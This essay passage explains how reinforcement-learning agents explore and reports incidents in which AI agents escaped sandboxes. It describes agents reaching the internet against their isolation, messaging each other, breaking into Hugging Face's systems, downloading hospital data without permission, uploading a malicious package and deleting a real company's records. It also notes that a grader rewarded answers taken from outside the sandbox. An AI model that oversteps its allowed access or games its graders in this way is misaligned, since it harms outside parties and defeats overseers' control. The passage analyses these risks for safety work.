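OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes training runs in May and June 2026 in which many of the environments were supposed to have no internet access. The agents found ways to reach the internet anyway and to exchange messages with one another. In July, during evaluations rather than training, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The earlier training may have contributed, because in one run that helped produce the model mainly responsible, agents probed the limits of their environment more and more often, and training reinforced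 this behaviour.

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns reward, so if a grader doesn't detect that an answer came from outside the sandbox, the agent learns to leave the sandbox. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an agent that downloaded 24 years of hospital data from a government website without permission, one of 19 incidents OpenAI had disclosed by mid-October. An automated grader marked some of the agent's answers correct. OpenAI says it has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation. This makes the sandbox safer, but agents that will work on the internet must then practise on an accurate imitation of it.

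Agents can also damage the machine that runs the sandbox. On DeepSeek's platform, an ordinary file search triggered a bug that crashed the core of the operating system. In another case, an agent's attempt to read protected files corrupted a file system and forced it to shut down. A snapshot can restore the agent's sandbox, but such accidents can disrupt other tasks that share the machine.

Anthropic's assessment of September 2026 covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told they were offline, but a misconfiguration had connected the evaluations to the internet. The incidents show that a sandbox's boundary can fail, but they don't show what happens when a model explores during training. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it.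 Another attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and deleted records. OpenAI disclosed that its models had exploited a real website after an outside evaluator made a similar mistake.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning, and found no other case as severe. This suggests such incidents are rare in its training, though an earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four.

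Claude Mythos 5, the model that uploaded the package, repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no single cause in the model's training. But the case shows a risk of relying on simulators, because reckless actions are harmless only if the agent really is in one.

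### Exploration that continues after training

Even a perfect simulator makes exploration safe only while the agent is inside it. Some AI safety researchers distinguish exploration across training episodes from exploration within an episode. An agent explores across episodes when it gives up reward now so that the training algorithm can find a better policy for later episodes. It explores within an episode when it gathers information it can use before the episode ends, as the rover does when it looks from the ledge.

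Exploration across episodes doesn't help the agent in the current episode, so designers have to add it deliberately, through random actions or an exploration bonus. They can switch it off when training ends. Exploration within an episode raises the reward for the current task, so it becomes part of the policy without a bonus, and the agent still explores this way in the real world.

Random exploration is fairly easy to contain. If the policy is safe without it, engineers only have to make sure that the surroundings can tolerate some random actions. Learned exploration is harder to contain because it serves whatever goal the agent has. The agents that searched other companies' systems for answers were exploring in this sense, since the information would have helped them finish their current task. If training has given an agent a goal its designers did not intend, the agent will explore to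 pursue that goal. It has no reason to collect data that would help its designers discover and correct the mistake.

One of the developers of Safety Gym, an older set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning, expects the boundary between episodes to fade, and the distinction with it. People learn throughout their lives without episodes, and future agents may do the same. Whether training rewards a particular kind of exploration would still matter, because designers can't simply switch off behavior the agent has learned in training. However, an agent that keeps learning after deployment can't start afresh in a later episode. A simulator can give it a good first policy, but it must do the rest of its learning where mistakes may be permanent.
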